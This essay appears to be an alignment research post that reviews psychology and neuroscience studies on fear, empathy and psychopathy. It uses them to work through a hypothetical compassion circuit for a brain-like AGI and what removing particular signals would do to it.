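Shared genes or the child's own temperament could also link a warm relationship to good behaviour, but neither explains the central result well. A patient, agreeable mother may pass on her disposition to her child, who would then behave well even if she had never played with him. An easy child also makes it easier for a mother to be responsive. But if agreeable genes produced both the warm relationship and the good behaviour, the two should go together in fearful children as well as in fearless ones. The genetic explanation would need the further assumption that the genes affect rule-keeping only in children with little fear.

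Broussard and colleagues describe an adoption study in which observers rated children's fear and affiliation at 18 months. The children low in both had more callous-unemotional traits at 27 months, according to their adoptive mothers. Adoptive mothers are not usually related to the child, so a temperament shared through genes cannot explain the link. The child's own genes could still be responsible for the low fear, the low affiliation and the callousness. The result also concerns the child's temperament, so it does not show that a good relationship protects children against callousness.

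The most direct test would be to make a randomly chosen group of parents more responsive, and then see whether their fearless children developed a stronger conscience. Kim and colleagues did something close to this in their low-income sample. A random half of the mothers practised child-centred play for about ten weeks, while the rest played with their children as usual. Afterwards, the children in the two groups did not differ in their discomfort over the broken toy or in their behaviour problems, so the researchers combined the groups.

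## Whether empathy needs a capacity for fear

Kochanska's studies don't show whether a person with no fear could feel for others. If people need the circuits that produce their own fear and pain in order to be troubled by someone else's, removing fear from a brain-like AGI might also remove its concern for other people's suffering.

"Empathy" covers several abilities, and *The Benefits and Costs of Empathy in Moral Decision Making* (2025) separates three of them. Emotional contagion is catching someone else's feeling, as when panic spreads through an aeroplane cabin. Perspective taking is working out what someone thinks or feels. Empathic concern is warm feeling for someone in need. A con man may be excellent at perspective taking and have no concern for his victims, and a passenger who catches the panic may trample the person in the next seat. Fear might be necessary for one of these abilities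 but not the others.

### A victim's tears as a brake

When a losing dog bares its throat in a fight, the winner usually stops attacking. In *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality* (1995), the British psychologist James Blair drew on such behavior to propose that people have a similar "violence inhibition mechanism", which responds to signs of distress such as a sad face or crying. It interrupts what the person is doing and raises arousal, and the person normally finds this unpleasant.

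Suppose a boy hits his sister and she cries. The mechanism stops him and he feels bad. After this has happened several times, just thinking about hitting her triggers the mechanism. The learning works as in Mowrer's theory, but her tears replace the father's shout, so nobody has to punish the boy. Unlike Mowrer's theory, Blair's also explains why the boy would treat his sister differently from a flowerbed, since only his sister can cry.

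Blair thought that children learn in this way to distinguish moral rules from conventions. Most young children say that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would be fine with the teacher's permission. Blair questioned ten psychopathic offenders and ten others, and found that the psychopaths did not draw this distinction. They treated conventions as strictly as moral rules, which Blair attributed to a wish to seem reformed. They also mentioned the victim's welfare less often than the others did. However, Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, note that some later studies found no clear relationship between psychopathy and the ability to distinguish moral rules from conventions.

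Blair and his colleagues also measured sweating, in a 1997 study of 18 psychopathic prisoners and 18 others. The psychopaths reacted less than the others to pictures of people in distress, but about as strongly to threatening pictures. This suggests that a person can react normally to threats but weakly to another person's distress. The study was small, though, and a picture is a mild threat compared with the shocks in Lykken's experiments.

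On Blair's account, restraint depends on an aversive signal, but not on fear of punishment. Decety, Norman and colleagues (2012), in *A neurobehavioral evolutionary perspective on the mechanisms underlying empathy*, likewise argue that seeing distress triggers an aversive response, which can inhibit aggression and prompt help. They cite a 1959 experiment in which rats that had learned to press a lever for food stopped pressing when each press shocked a neighbouring rat.

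A signal like this could make a machine safer without making it care. The rat may have stopped only because the neighbour's reaction was unpleasant to it, and a boy who hates the sound of crying could leave the room. But Blair's signal at least depends on the right thing, the victim's state, rather than on what an authority will do.

### Recognising fear and minding it

Psychopaths are often bad at recognising fear in other people. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* cites three meta-analyses that found this deficit, one of which found that it was larger than the deficit for any other emotion. The review also describes an interview with a psychopathic bank robber who had noticed that tellers shook, and that one had vomited on the money, but didn't know why. He guessed that he would be afraid if someone pointed a gun at him, but said he wouldn't throw up.

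The review's explanation is that people recognise a feeling by producing a weak version of it in themselves. From there one can argue that concern depends on fear:

1. People recognise a feeling in someone else by partly reproducing it in themselves.
2. Someone with no capacity for fear cannot reproduce fear.
3. So that person cannot recognise fear in others.
4. Nobody can feel concern about a fear they do not recognise.
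5. So a fearless person cannot feel concern for someone because that person is frightened.

Even if every step of the argument is right, a fearless person could still care about people who are hungry, bereaved or in pain. The first premise is false of recognition in general, because software can label frightened faces without feeling anything. It might still be true of human brains, or of the quick, involuntary recognition that makes people care.

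Cardinale and Marsh studied how psychopathic traits relate to people's views on frightening others. In their first study, 40 people from Georgetown University and the surrounding area read 100 statements, some of them threats such as "You better watch your back". People with more psychopathic traits thought it more acceptable to make the threats (a correlation of 0.35). They were also less likely to say that the threats would frighten them (−0.38) or someone else (−0.29), though the last result was less certain. Their lower reported fear statistically accounted for part of why they found the threats more acceptable, as we would expect if empathy needs a capacity for fear.

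The next two studies, with 39 and 51 people, separated fear from injury. In one scenario, a stranger in a park laughs at you and you throw a rock at him. The rock either knocks him out or just misses, and he either sees it coming or doesn't. People with below-average psychopathic traits thought it was worse to frighten the stranger without hurting him than to miss him without his noticing. People with above-average traits saw little difference between these two cases, though they condemned injuring him as much as the other group did. The finding is fragile because it appeared only when the researchers split the participants into high and low scorers, and in the last study the difference between these groups just missed statistical significance.

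Both groups agreed about how frightened the stranger was. The high scorers seem to have recognised his fear but given it little moral weight, although the researchers had made the fear obvious and could easily have missed a subtler failure of recognition. The high scorers' own fearlessness probably did not make them lenient. In the last study, leniency correlated with impulsive antisociality (0.38) but not with fearless dominance. Planned aggression also correlated with impulsive antisociality (0.53). Among López and colleagues' students, by contrast, fear conditioning was weak in the bold ones but not in the antisocial ones.

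Other studies cast doubt on the recognition deficit itself. In *Socioemotional processing of morally-laden behavior and their consequences on others*, inmates watched short clips of one person helping or harming another, and those high in psychopathy named the recipient's emotion more accurately than controls did. *Neural responses to morally laden interactions in female inmates with psychopathy* (Yoder, Harenski and colleagues, 2021) found that psychopathic traits made no difference to accuracy. In a study of offenders covered by PsyPost's *Psychopathy linked to fear-specific reductions in brain activity when taking another's perspective* (2021), psychopaths had trouble identifying happiness and sadness as well as fear, but their brain activity was unusually low only for fear.

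Attention may explain some of the failures. People with amygdala damage and children with psychopathic traits both get better at recognising frightened faces when someone tells them to look at the eyes. Marsh's review counters that psychopaths also miss fear in voices and in written statements, where there are no eyes to look at. That is a fair objection, but psychopaths may pay little attention to other people's feelings in any form. According to the National Academies' *Unraveling the Neurobiology of Empathy and Compassion* (2025), Valeria Gazzola's group found that people with psychopathy showed weak activity in empathy-related circuits while watching emotional scenes, but could increase it when asked.

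Gillespie and colleagues found that students with more callous traits were worse at recognising fearful faces, but callousness did not predict how anxious the students generally felt. Difficulty noticing fear in others seems more reliably linked to not caring about them than to being calm oneself. Callousness could be the cause of the poor recognition, since people get little practice at reading feelings that don't interest them.

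### People who have never felt pain

No known group of people has lacked fear completely from birth, but people with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare inherited condition, have never felt pain, even from burns or broken bones. If people can recognise only the feelings they can have themselves, these patients should be unable to understand pain in anyone else.

In *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?* (2006), the neurologist Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues tested twelve people born unable to feel pain. The patients recognised pain in facial expressions about as well as healthy people did. They had more difficulty when they saw or read about an injury but could not see or hear the victim's reaction, and they tended to underestimate how much it hurt. Those with more emotional empathy underestimated it less. In *Can We Share a Pain We Never Felt?* (2009), similar patients had their brains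 scanned while they looked at injuries and pained faces. They showed normal responses in the anterior insula and the middle part of the cingulate cortex, which respond both to one's own pain and to other people's.

This is strong evidence against the premise in its simple form. Because the patients had never felt pain, they were worse at judging some injuries, but they could still recognise pain and respond to it. By analogy, a machine without fear might not realise that a dark car park is frightening until it saw someone hurrying through it, and would then have to learn this as the patients learned about burns.

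The patients did have other unpleasant feelings, including fear and grief, and may have understood pain by comparing it with those. A machine that lacked only fear would be in much the same position, but a machine that had never found anything bad would have no basis for comparison.

### People who give a kidney to a stranger

If psychopaths care little because they respond weakly to fear in others, unusually generous people might respond strongly. Georgetown University Medical Center's *Brain Structure of Kidney Donors May Make Them More Altruistic* describes how Abigail Marsh's group tested this idea with people who had donated a kidney to a stranger, which fewer than 350 Americans do each year. The group showed fearful, angry and neutral faces to 19 donors and 20 people who had never donated an organ, and scanned their brains as they looked. The donors showed more activity in the right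 amygdala than the others did when the faces were fearful. Their right amygdala was also 8% larger on average, according to Discover's *Seat of Selflessness Found in Brains of Extreme Altruists*, and the review *Psychopathy to Altruism* reports that it was still larger after the researchers accounted for overall brain size.

*Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress* (O'Connell, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues, 2019), a later study from the same laboratory, compared the donors' reactions to their own fear with their reactions to someone else's. The researchers scanned 29 donors and 28 controls as each watched a stranger wait for and then receive painful pressure on the thumbnail, and later as they went through it themselves. They trained a program to tell from a participant's brain activity whether that person was waiting for pain or for something harmless,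 then tested it on activity recorded while the same person watched the stranger wait. If the program still worked, the participant's brain was representing the stranger's fear somewhat as it represented the participant's own.

In the left anterior insula, the program did better with donors than with controls. The researchers also asked everyone to watch again while imagining the stranger's feelings. Donors and controls then no longer differed in how they represented the stranger's pain, but they still differed in how they represented the stranger's fear, now in the cingulate cortex. This suggests that the donors are better at empathising with fear and not just more inclined to try.

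The donors were no more fearful than the controls. They rated their own fear while waiting at 3.4 on average, against 3.7 for the controls, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also needed about 40 pounds per square inch of pressure to report the same pain that controls reported at about 26. So using some of the machinery of one's own fear to represent someone else's does not require unusual fearfulness. But everyone in the study had an ordinary capacity for fear, so the study cannot show what would happen without one.

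The amygdala result is open to another reading too, because a donor's amygdala may be starting a caring response when it reacts to a frightened face, not reproducing the fear. *Would you risk your life for a total stranger?*, in The Conversation, explains that the amygdala and the periaqueductal grey also help mammals care for vulnerable young. Marsh's review adds that a fearful face resembles a baby's and tends to attract people more than it repels them.

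Tobias Grossmann, a developmental psychologist, told the National Academies workshop that infants start to look preferentially at fearful faces at around seven months, and that those with a stronger preference were more likely to help others at 14 months. This finding is about noticing fear in others, not being easily frightened, although Grossmann does think that human infants' unusual fearfulness helps them grow into cooperative adults. Secure attachment is also associated with stronger responses to fear, so an infant's relationship with a parent may explain part of the link between attention to fearful faces and later helping.

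### Calming the helper

Drugs provide a more direct test, because an experimenter can reduce a rat's anxiety and see whether it still helps. In *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* (2016), Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues shut one rat in a plastic tube and left its cagemate free. Only the free rat could open the door, and most rats need a few days to learn how. Before each of 12 daily sessions, some free rats received midazolam, an anti-anxiety drug related to Valium. Others received salt water or nadolol, which blocks many of adrenaline's effects on the body but does not enter the brain. Other rats faced a tube containing five chocolate chips. The table gives the average number of sessions, out of 12, in which a rat opened the door.

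| Treatment | Trapped cagemate (16 rats per group) | Chocolate (8 rats per group) |
|---|---|---|
| No injection | 5.7 | not tested |
| Salt water | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Nadolol | 4.3 | not tested |
| Midazolam, low dose | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| Midazolam, high dose | 1.0 | 5.0 |

The high dose nearly stopped the rats from freeing a companion. Sleepiness or clumsiness cannot explain this, because rats on the same dose opened the door for chocolate. Nadolol made no difference, so the rats did not need a pounding heart to help. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues conclude that a free rat must share some of the trapped rat's distress before it will help.

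The low dose fits this explanation less well. Rats given it were much readier to fetch chocolate, perhaps because they were less afraid to cross the open arena, but they freed a companion about as often as rats injected with salt water. If the drug reduced their fear, it did so without much reducing their help. However, these rats helped less consistently and did not get faster with practice. The drug may also make food more attractive, which would explain the chocolate result without any change in fear. Midazolam acts throughout the brain, and drugs of its type can reduce the release of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, so reduced anxiety may not be what stopped rats from helping at the high dose.

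The researchers made another 20 rats watch a trapped cagemate they could not free, and measured the rise in a stress hormone. Rats with the largest rise were later the slowest to open the door, and the size of the rise accounted for about half of the variation in how quickly the rats opened it. The researchers propose that moderate distress is best for helping, because some distress gives a rat a reason to act but too much leaves it unable to.

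Researchers still dispute whether these rats are helping. They may want company, or just enjoy opening doors. *Female rats release a trapped cagemate* (Blystad, Andersen and Johansen, 2019) reports that rats opened the door sooner and more often for a cagemate than for an empty tube. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of rescue behaviour, describes rats that pulled a chain to let a soaked companion escape into a chamber where they could not join it. But it also describes rats that, after learning to free a companion, kept opening the tube just as readily when it was empty.

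A newer experiment weakens the connection with anxiety specifically, because a drug apparently doesn't have to be a tranquilliser to disrupt helping. *The entactogen MDMA (3,4-methylenedioxymethamphetamine, "Ecstasy") disrupts helping behaviour*, published in April 2026, tested 67 pairs of rats. One rat in each pair was in water, and the partners changed every day. MDMA makes many people feel closer to others, but it disrupted helping in the rats.

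Rodent research also has trouble testing whether concern could work without distress. According to the review *In search of prosociality in rodents*, all 37 studies that used a helping task included something aversive, such as a trap, water or a shock. Sharing food is a useful comparison because no animal is in danger. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues cite work in which rats preferred an option that also fed another rat, and lost this preference after damage to the amygdala. Since the amygdala matters even when there is nothing to fear, its involvement in helping is weak evidence that helping depends on fear.

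### Lorazepam and a sham painkiller

The anti-anxiety drug lorazepam changed people's moral judgements in one experiment. Adam Perkins and his colleagues gave 40 healthy volunteers a placebo, half a milligram of lorazepam and a full milligram on different occasions, and asked them about moral dilemmas (*A Dose of Ruthlessness*, 2013). The more lorazepam they took, the more willing they were to approve of directly harming someone, whether for selfish reasons or to save more lives. The drug had no significant effect on their answers when the harm was remote or the dilemma didn't involve morality. It slowed decisions equally in all the dilemmas, so drowsiness probably doesn't explain the difference.

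The study suggests that anxiety restrains people from harming others, as Mowrer and Lykken would expect. It is weaker evidence about concern for others, because a volunteer on the drug might feel as much for the victim as before but worry less about becoming a killer, and the harm was imaginary. It is also only one study, and the drug reduces many inhibitions. Moreover, the South African women refused to sacrifice anyone even though they learned fear poorly.

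In *Placebo Analgesia and Its Opioidergic Regulation Suggest That Empathy for Pain Is Grounded in Self Pain* (2015), Markus Rütgen, Claus Lamm and colleagues in Vienna studied 102 people, some of whom took an inert pill they believed was a strong painkiller. The pill reduced both the pain they reported from electric shocks and the pain they thought another person felt from the shocks. The anterior insula and cingulate cortex also responded less in both cases. In a second experiment with 50 people, a drug that blocks the brain's opioids removed the pill's effects on both people's own pain and their ratings of the other person's pain.

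The opioid result makes it unlikely that people who thought they had taken a painkiller deliberately adjusted their ratings of the other person, because a blocker should not change a deliberate adjustment. *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain* (2022), a later study by the same group, found that a sham painkiller also made people work less hard to spare someone else pain. People's empathy for another person's pain therefore seems to depend partly on the system that makes their own pain hurt.

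These results can be reconciled with those from Danziger's patients. People who have always relied on their own pain to understand other people's may understand it less well when a pill dulls their own, while people who never felt pain may have learned another way. Similarly, removing a signal from a machine after training could do damage that leaving it out from the start would not. But the experiments reduced pain, not fear. Monique Smith, a neuroscientist who studies mice, told the National Academies workshop that witnessing pain and witnessing fear involve partly different circuits, with the nucleus accumbens active for pain and the amygdala for fear. A machine might therefore lose empathy for others' pain but keep it for their fear, or the reverse.

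### Concern that is not a wish to escape

If people help to end their own discomfort, they should help less when they can easily leave. In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981), the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues used this idea to separate empathic concern from personal distress. Forty-four female students watched, on what they thought was live television, a young woman called Elaine who seemed to be getting electric shocks and finding them hard to bear. The experimenter then asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place.

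Some students knew that if they refused, they would have to watch only two of the ten trials, while others would have to watch all ten. Batson also led half of them to believe that Elaine shared their values and interests, which generally makes people feel more for someone. Among students who thought Elaine was unlike them, 64% offered to take the shocks when they would otherwise have to keep watching, but only 18% did when they could soon leave. Among those who thought she was like them, 82% offered when they would have to keep watching and 91% when they could soon leave. The chance to leave made no real difference to this second group, which is hard to explain if they only wanted to stop feeling bad.

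Each condition had only 11 students, but Batson's group found much the same in a second experiment, which changed how students interpreted their feelings instead of how similar Elaine seemed. In the main challenge to this work, Robert Cialdini and his colleagues argued that people partly see themselves in someone they feel close to, so in helping that person they are in a sense helping themselves. The dispute is still open, according to the 2025 chapter on empathy. It does not much affect the question about fear, because on Cialdini's account too, the helper is not trying to escape an unpleasant feeling.

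Real altruists fit Batson's distinction. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* (Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues, 2023) compared 347 people who had done something exceptionally generous with 207 who had not. The altruists included heroic rescuers, aid workers, and donors of kidneys, livers and bone marrow. Four of the six groups reported less personal distress in emergencies than controls did. The most consistent difference was in "honesty-humility", an unwillingness to gain at other people's expense, which was higher in five groups. Experience may have made aid workers and rescuers calmer, but it is a less likely explanation for kidney donors, most of whom donate only once.

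People who aren't overwhelmed by distress may still feel some. O'Connell and colleagues point out that Batson increased concern by asking people to imagine how the other person felt, so concern may begin with sharing the feeling. The students who volunteered for Elaine probably found her shocks painful to watch. Batson showed that relieving their own distress was not their goal, but a feeling can draw someone's attention to a problem without being the reason they want to solve it.

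Studies of compassion training give some idea of how far concern for others can be separated from distress. In two studies (2013 and 2014), Olga Klimecki, Tania Singer and their colleagues showed people video clips of others suffering. When participants practised sharing the suffering, they felt worse. When they practised compassion, a form of meditation that extends warm wishes to others, they reported more positive feelings while watching the same kind of clips, and activity rose in brain regions associated with reward and affiliation. People who learned a memory technique instead showed no such change. An earlier study by the group found that compassion training also made people more helpful to strangers in a computer game, so the warmth was not just a way of avoiding the suffering.

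Participants in such studies still understood that suffering is bad, and they had experienced ordinary distress throughout their lives. But if someone can watch a flood victim, feel mostly warmth, and still want to help, then sustaining concern from moment to moment does not necessarily depend on displeasure.

Decety and colleagues suggest that this warmth might come from parental care. Mammals have to feed and protect their young, and parents find it rewarding to be with them. The researchers argue that the same motivation later extended to mates, friends and strangers. If so, concern for others is based mainly on reward rather than fear. But aversive signals still play a part. A good parent has to be troubled by a baby's screams as well as enjoy its company, and Decety and colleagues think that attachment uses the brain's pain system to signal that a relationship is under threat.

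The 2025 chapter describes prairie voles that groom a stressed cagemate after matching its rise in stress hormone. They groom familiar animals this way but not strangers, and they stop if experimenters block oxytocin in the anterior cingulate cortex. The voles seem to catch the other animal's distress, but a bond determines whether they comfort it.

### Whether morality needs empathy

Some philosophers think a person can be moral without empathy, which would make it less important whether empathy needs fear. Jesse Prinz defends this view in *Is Empathy Necessary for Morality?* (2011). He points out that people condemn tax evasion and other wrongs that have no particular victim, and that they can resent a wrong done to themselves without empathising with anybody. He thinks moral judgement depends on emotions such as anger, disgust and guilt. This does little to show that a machine without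 fear could care about others, because guilt and disgust are aversive too, and Prinz is explaining how people judge actions, not why they care about each other. Lamm makes the related point that empathy is not inherently moral, since feeling what someone else feels does not by itself lead to helping them.

In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), Jeanette Kennett notes that many autistic people find it hard to tell what others are feeling, yet are conscientious, dislike unfairness and are upset to learn that they have hurt someone. Psychopaths may be good at telling what others are feeling but not care. She concludes that moral agency depends less on empathy than on a concern to act for good reasons.

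The comparison shows that people can have difficulty reading feelings without being callous, which counts against inferring a lack of concern from poor recognition. It is less convincing as an example of morality without empathy, because an autistic man who is distressed to find he has hurt a friend cares about the friend's pain, even if someone had to tell him about it. Damian Milton, an autistic researcher, also disputes the idea that autistic people simply lack empathy. He describes a "double empathy problem", in which autistic and non-autistic people misread each other.

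### Which signals concern depends on

The results suggest that, of the five signals "fear" can mean, innate reactions to danger are the safest to remove. The psychopaths Blair studied reacted normally to threatening pictures but weakly to distress, and kidney donors are not unusually afraid for themselves. S.M.'s case shows that an adult can lose nearly all fear of outside threats and stay generous. The remaining worry is that other people's fear might be harder to understand without these reactions.

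The lorazepam result is mainly evidence about the role of anticipatory anxiety in restraint, because the drug changed what people were willing to do to a victim. Midazolam may have acted on the same signal, but it affected so much else that the rat results do not settle the question. The nadolol results show that rats can help without the full bodily arousal of alarm, but nobody has tested whether they could help without any alerting in the brain.

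Displeasure at someone else's distress is the signal with the most evidence behind it. Blair's mechanism consists of it, the high dose of midazolam probably reduced it, and the sham painkiller reduced something close to it. The results from Batson's students and the compassion trainees suggest that people can act from concern without trying to get rid of this displeasure, but not that they could have developed concern without ever feeling it. Leaving it out would be much riskier than leaving out the fear of snakes.

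There is almost no evidence on whether empathy needs some kind of negative reward, because no person or rat has ever lacked every kind. Even Danziger's patients, who had never felt pain, had felt fear and sadness.

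## What removing fear would do to a human-like compassion circuit

Drugs and brain damage rarely remove only one signal. Midazolam acts throughout a rat's brain, and S.M. lost part of her learning system along with her fear. Byrnes has proposed a mechanism for human compassion that is detailed enough for us to delete a single signal on paper and work out what changes, although nobody has yet shown that the brain contains this mechanism.

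### From noticing a person to minding how she feels

Byrnes describes the circuit in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). The Steering Subsystem (the hypothalamus and brainstem) supplies the reward when a friend is happy. The circuit has to work even though this subsystem cannot interpret the unlabelled pattern of activity that the cortex uses to store a thought such as "Zoe is upset".

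The compassion circuit starts with crude innate detectors for faces, voices and the way people walk. Any of these can switch on what Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). One of Byrnes's Thought Assessors lets the flag come on even when someone is only thinking about a person, much as people get jumpy when told there is a spider behind them.

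The next step is a "transient empathetic simulation". Normally the brain's model of how one feels has to agree with signals from one's own body. Byrnes proposes that the flag breaks this link for a fraction of a second, so the model settles on whatever feeling best fits one's other thoughts. Someone who has just turned to look at Zoe is thinking about Zoe, so the feeling is probably hers. A predictor that learned from one's own past feelings then passes it to the Steering Subsystem as pleasure or displeasure.

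In Byrnes's scheme, that predictor learns only while a person is attending to their own body. If it kept learning while the link was broken, it would learn that Zoe's stubbed toe never comes with pain in the person's own foot, and would stop responding to her. A separate predictor learns how Zoe usually affects that person. If she is a bullying boss, seeing her come down the corridor is stressful even on days when she is cheerful.

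Byrnes admits that the word "simulation" may overstate what happens. The process might only be a learned association between seeing Zoe and the idea of stress, without any attempt to take her perspective.

Two more quantities turn the perceived feeling into a reward. One is the friend-or-enemy setting, which decides whether Zoe's displeasure feels bad or good. The other is a brief jump in one's own arousal on noticing her, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. Byrnes feels warmly towards both his neighbour and his boss, but he reacts more strongly to his boss's moods because more depends on them. A simple way to write the circuit is

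reward = F × A × P

where F is the friend setting, A is one's own arousal and P is the other person's perceived feeling. When F is positive, the result is Sympathy Reward, or Approval Reward if the other person is thinking about oneself at the time. The formula leaves some things out. For example, Byrnes thinks that very high arousal is unpleasant in itself, whatever the other person feels.

He is confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, fairly confident about the empathetic simulation, and much less confident about the compassion circuit he builds from them. He calls that circuit speculative and "oversimplified at best", and a May 2026 preprint version still presents the whole account as a sketch. He doesn't know where the friend setting is, but suggests that researchers could look for the flag by tracing where the brainstem's face detector sends its output.

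The sketch does fit the case of S.M. Byrnes guesses that the predictor for how other people affect oneself is in the amygdala, and that the predictor for their feelings is in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex. If so, S.M. lost the first and kept the second, and her compassion should have survived. But Byrnes knew about her case long before he proposed the circuit, so the fit doesn't count as a successful prediction.

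### A technician in a lift

Suppose a machine has this circuit, and a technician it treats as a friend is stuck in a lift with a sprained wrist. The numbers here are invented and serve only as an illustration. The friend setting is +1 and the machine's arousal is 0.8. It perceives her feeling as −10, of which −6 is fear and −4 is pain. The circuit's output is therefore

1 × 0.8 × (−10) = −8

If the machine keeps watching and does nothing, it scores −8. Freeing her would bring her feeling back to 0 but take 3 units of effort, for a score of −3. Thinking about something else would score 0 if nothing drew the machine's attention back to her, but suppose something does half of the time, for an average score of −4. Helping is then the best option. The table shows what happens after each removal.

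| Signal removed | Keep watching | Look away | Help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −8 | −4 | −3 | Helps |
| Innate threat reactions, if the machine can then no longer perceive her fear | −3.2 | −1.6 | −3 | Looks away |
| Anticipatory anxiety, if nothing else draws attention back | −8 | 0 | −3 | Looks away |
| Half of arousal | −4 | −2 | −3 | Looks away |
| All arousal | 0 | 0 | −3 | Does not help |
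| Displeasure at her distress | 0 | 0 | −3 | Does not help |
| All negative reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | Indifferent |

Some of these results depend on the numbers. If helping carried a penalty of 1 instead of 3, a machine with half the arousal would still help, and so would one that could perceive only her pain. But with any penalty above zero, a machine would have no reason to help if it had no arousal, had no displeasure at her distress, or could look away and never think of her again.

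### A feeling the machine has never had

Removing the innate reactions to danger would leave the formula intact, since none of its three terms is a reaction to a threat to oneself. But it could impair P, the machine's perception of what someone else feels. The predictor that reads the technician's fear learns from the machine's own feelings, so if the machine has never been afraid, the predictor has had no examples of fear to learn from. For this reason, Byrnes warns about leaving out a major emotion in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*.

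The damage might be limited, because the compassion circuit responds to displeasure in general and doesn't process fear separately. If the machine disliked being damaged or failing at a task, it would still have a working predictor of displeasure. Whether the technician's fear triggered that predictor would depend on how closely the machine's concept of being afraid resembled its concepts of things it disliked. People born unable to feel pain can still recognise pain in others, which suggests that lacking a feeling usually only partly impairs the response to it in others.

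Removing threat reactions would also change whom the machine finds important. Byrnes thinks tall people raise our arousal because they could beat us up. A machine without that reaction would take less notice of intimidating people, which would not disadvantage the technician.

Removing fear could even have a benefit, by making a machine less likely to enjoy frightening people. Byrnes suspects that people have an innate "drive to feel feared", which makes dominating others rewarding. He would build this drive from the same parts as compassion, including a predictor that learns from a person's own fear to detect fear in others. In a machine that had never felt fear, the predictor would have nothing to learn from, so the drive would not work. The machine would be slower to comfort a frightened person for the same reason.

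### Why anyone keeps looking at suffering

The circuit makes a friend's suffering unpleasant to think about, and the easiest way to relieve that feeling is usually to stop thinking about it. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes lists other ways to get the same relief. People can decide that the sufferer is an enemy or doesn't matter, stop seeing him as a person, or persuade themselves that he is doing fine, as a manager who has just laid off forty people may find it easy to believe that they will soon get better jobs.

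Byrnes therefore finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to suffering than that they ignore it. Part of his explanation is anxiety, which pulls people's attention back to what worries them even when they would rather think about something else. He also mentions love, a general drive to think about and spend time with other people, and the pleasure of imagining that others admire one's compassion.

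In the example, anxiety keeps the machine's attention on the technician half of the time. The machine looks away if her distress comes back to mind less than three-eighths of the time, because 3/8 of −8 is −3, the score for helping. Removing anticipatory anxiety would make it easier for the machine to look away, but would not weaken its sympathy while it was looking at her.

People probably don't need anxiety to care about others. S.M. hardly feels any, yet she says she gave her coat to a homeless man. Most of the students in Batson's experiment who felt concern for Elaine offered to help her even when they could soon stop watching. Something other than worry about themselves seems to have kept them thinking about her.

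A designer could also try to direct the machine's attention. In Byrnes's model, when the brainstem detects a spider, it forces the cortex to attend to it and produces the jittery feeling through a separate output. A machine could have a similar reflex for people in distress, without the anxiety. Byrnes suggests rewarding the machine for paying attention to people. That would help, but a reward for attending to people in general would give the machine no reason to attend to the technician in the lift rather than her cheerful colleagues in the canteen.

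### Turning down arousal

Arousal multiplies everything else in the formula, so halving it halves the machine's sympathy. With no arousal, the machine could perceive that the technician was terrified, classify her as a friend, and still have no motive to do anything about it. Designers seem more likely to remove arousal by accident than any of the other four signals, because a machine that never gets agitated sounds safe.

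Designers could avoid the problem by fixing Byrnes's arousal signal, A, at a constant value instead of reducing it to zero. The machine would then be as calm on the outside as they liked, but would still care about the people it noticed. It would also care equally about a neighbour and a boss. This might improve on the human arrangement, because in humans A tracks how much a person matters to oneself, which is a poor guide to how much help that person needs. However, the machine could react more strongly to an emergency only through P.

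Byrnes has used weak arousal to explain psychopathy. In 2018, Drayton and colleagues reported showing 106 male prisoners pictures of a figure in a room with dots on the walls and asking how many dots the prisoners themselves could see. Most people answer more slowly when the figure can see a different number, because they take in its point of view without meaning to. The more psychopathic prisoners slowed down less. But when they had to report what the figure saw, their own view interfered as much as it did for anyone else.

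In a 2004 experiment by Blair and colleagues, people saw one number at a time and decided whether to press a key. Pressing won points for four of the numbers and lost points for four others. Psychopaths learned to press for the winning numbers as well as other people did, but they kept pressing for the losing ones, and larger losses did not make them press less.

One conclusion for AI safety is that nobody should build a machine that can choose whether to consider other people's minds, or one that cannot learn from punishment. On this view, a machine should have to predict how each action would affect others before taking it. This requirement is sensible but incomplete. A torturer also predicts his victim's reactions carefully, so prediction restrains a machine only if the machine values the people affected.

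Byrnes, commenting on this argument, doubted that psychopaths have a broken ability to take other people's perspectives or to learn. He suggested social feelings such as guilt and shame may instead be much fainter in them. If noticing what others feel brings little reward, a child will not practise it, and by adulthood it won't be automatic. Similarly, psychopaths may keep pressing for the losing numbers because they hardly mind losing points and enjoy seeing what happens. He also thought low arousal might lead some of them to torment others for stimulation. If so, a machine with blunted arousal and a drive for excitement could actively hurt people, not just be indifferent to them.

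He offered all this as speculation, but part of it is testable. He predicts that people with generally low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, will care more about status relative to compassion. He has not tested this, and research on boldness gives it little support, since bold people are not especially callous. But someone who stays calm on a cliff may react normally to a friend's tears, so the studies would need to measure arousal in response to people. S.M.'s case is consistent with his view, since she was not afraid in the haunted house but was still excited by it.

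Byrnes also doubts that punishment has much to do with caring. He does not think that being punished for breaking society's rules is why he minds his children suffering, and he expects that a psychopath raised entirely on rewards would still be a psychopath. His circuit fits this view because it needs no history of punishment, although it does need some history of displeasure for its predictor to learn from.

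### Shifting rewards and cutting them off

If the designer removes only the machine's displeasure at other people's distress, the circuit outputs zero whenever it would have output a negative value. The machine then has a reason to free the technician if getting out would delight her, but not if it would only end her misery.

An AGI missing the negative half of the circuit would also inflict pain for trivial benefits. For example, if a treatment would cause a friend an hour of agony and then a minute of mild pleasure, the AGI would recognise the agony but give it no weight. The hour would score zero and the minute slightly more than zero, so the AGI would prefer the treatment to leaving the friend alone.

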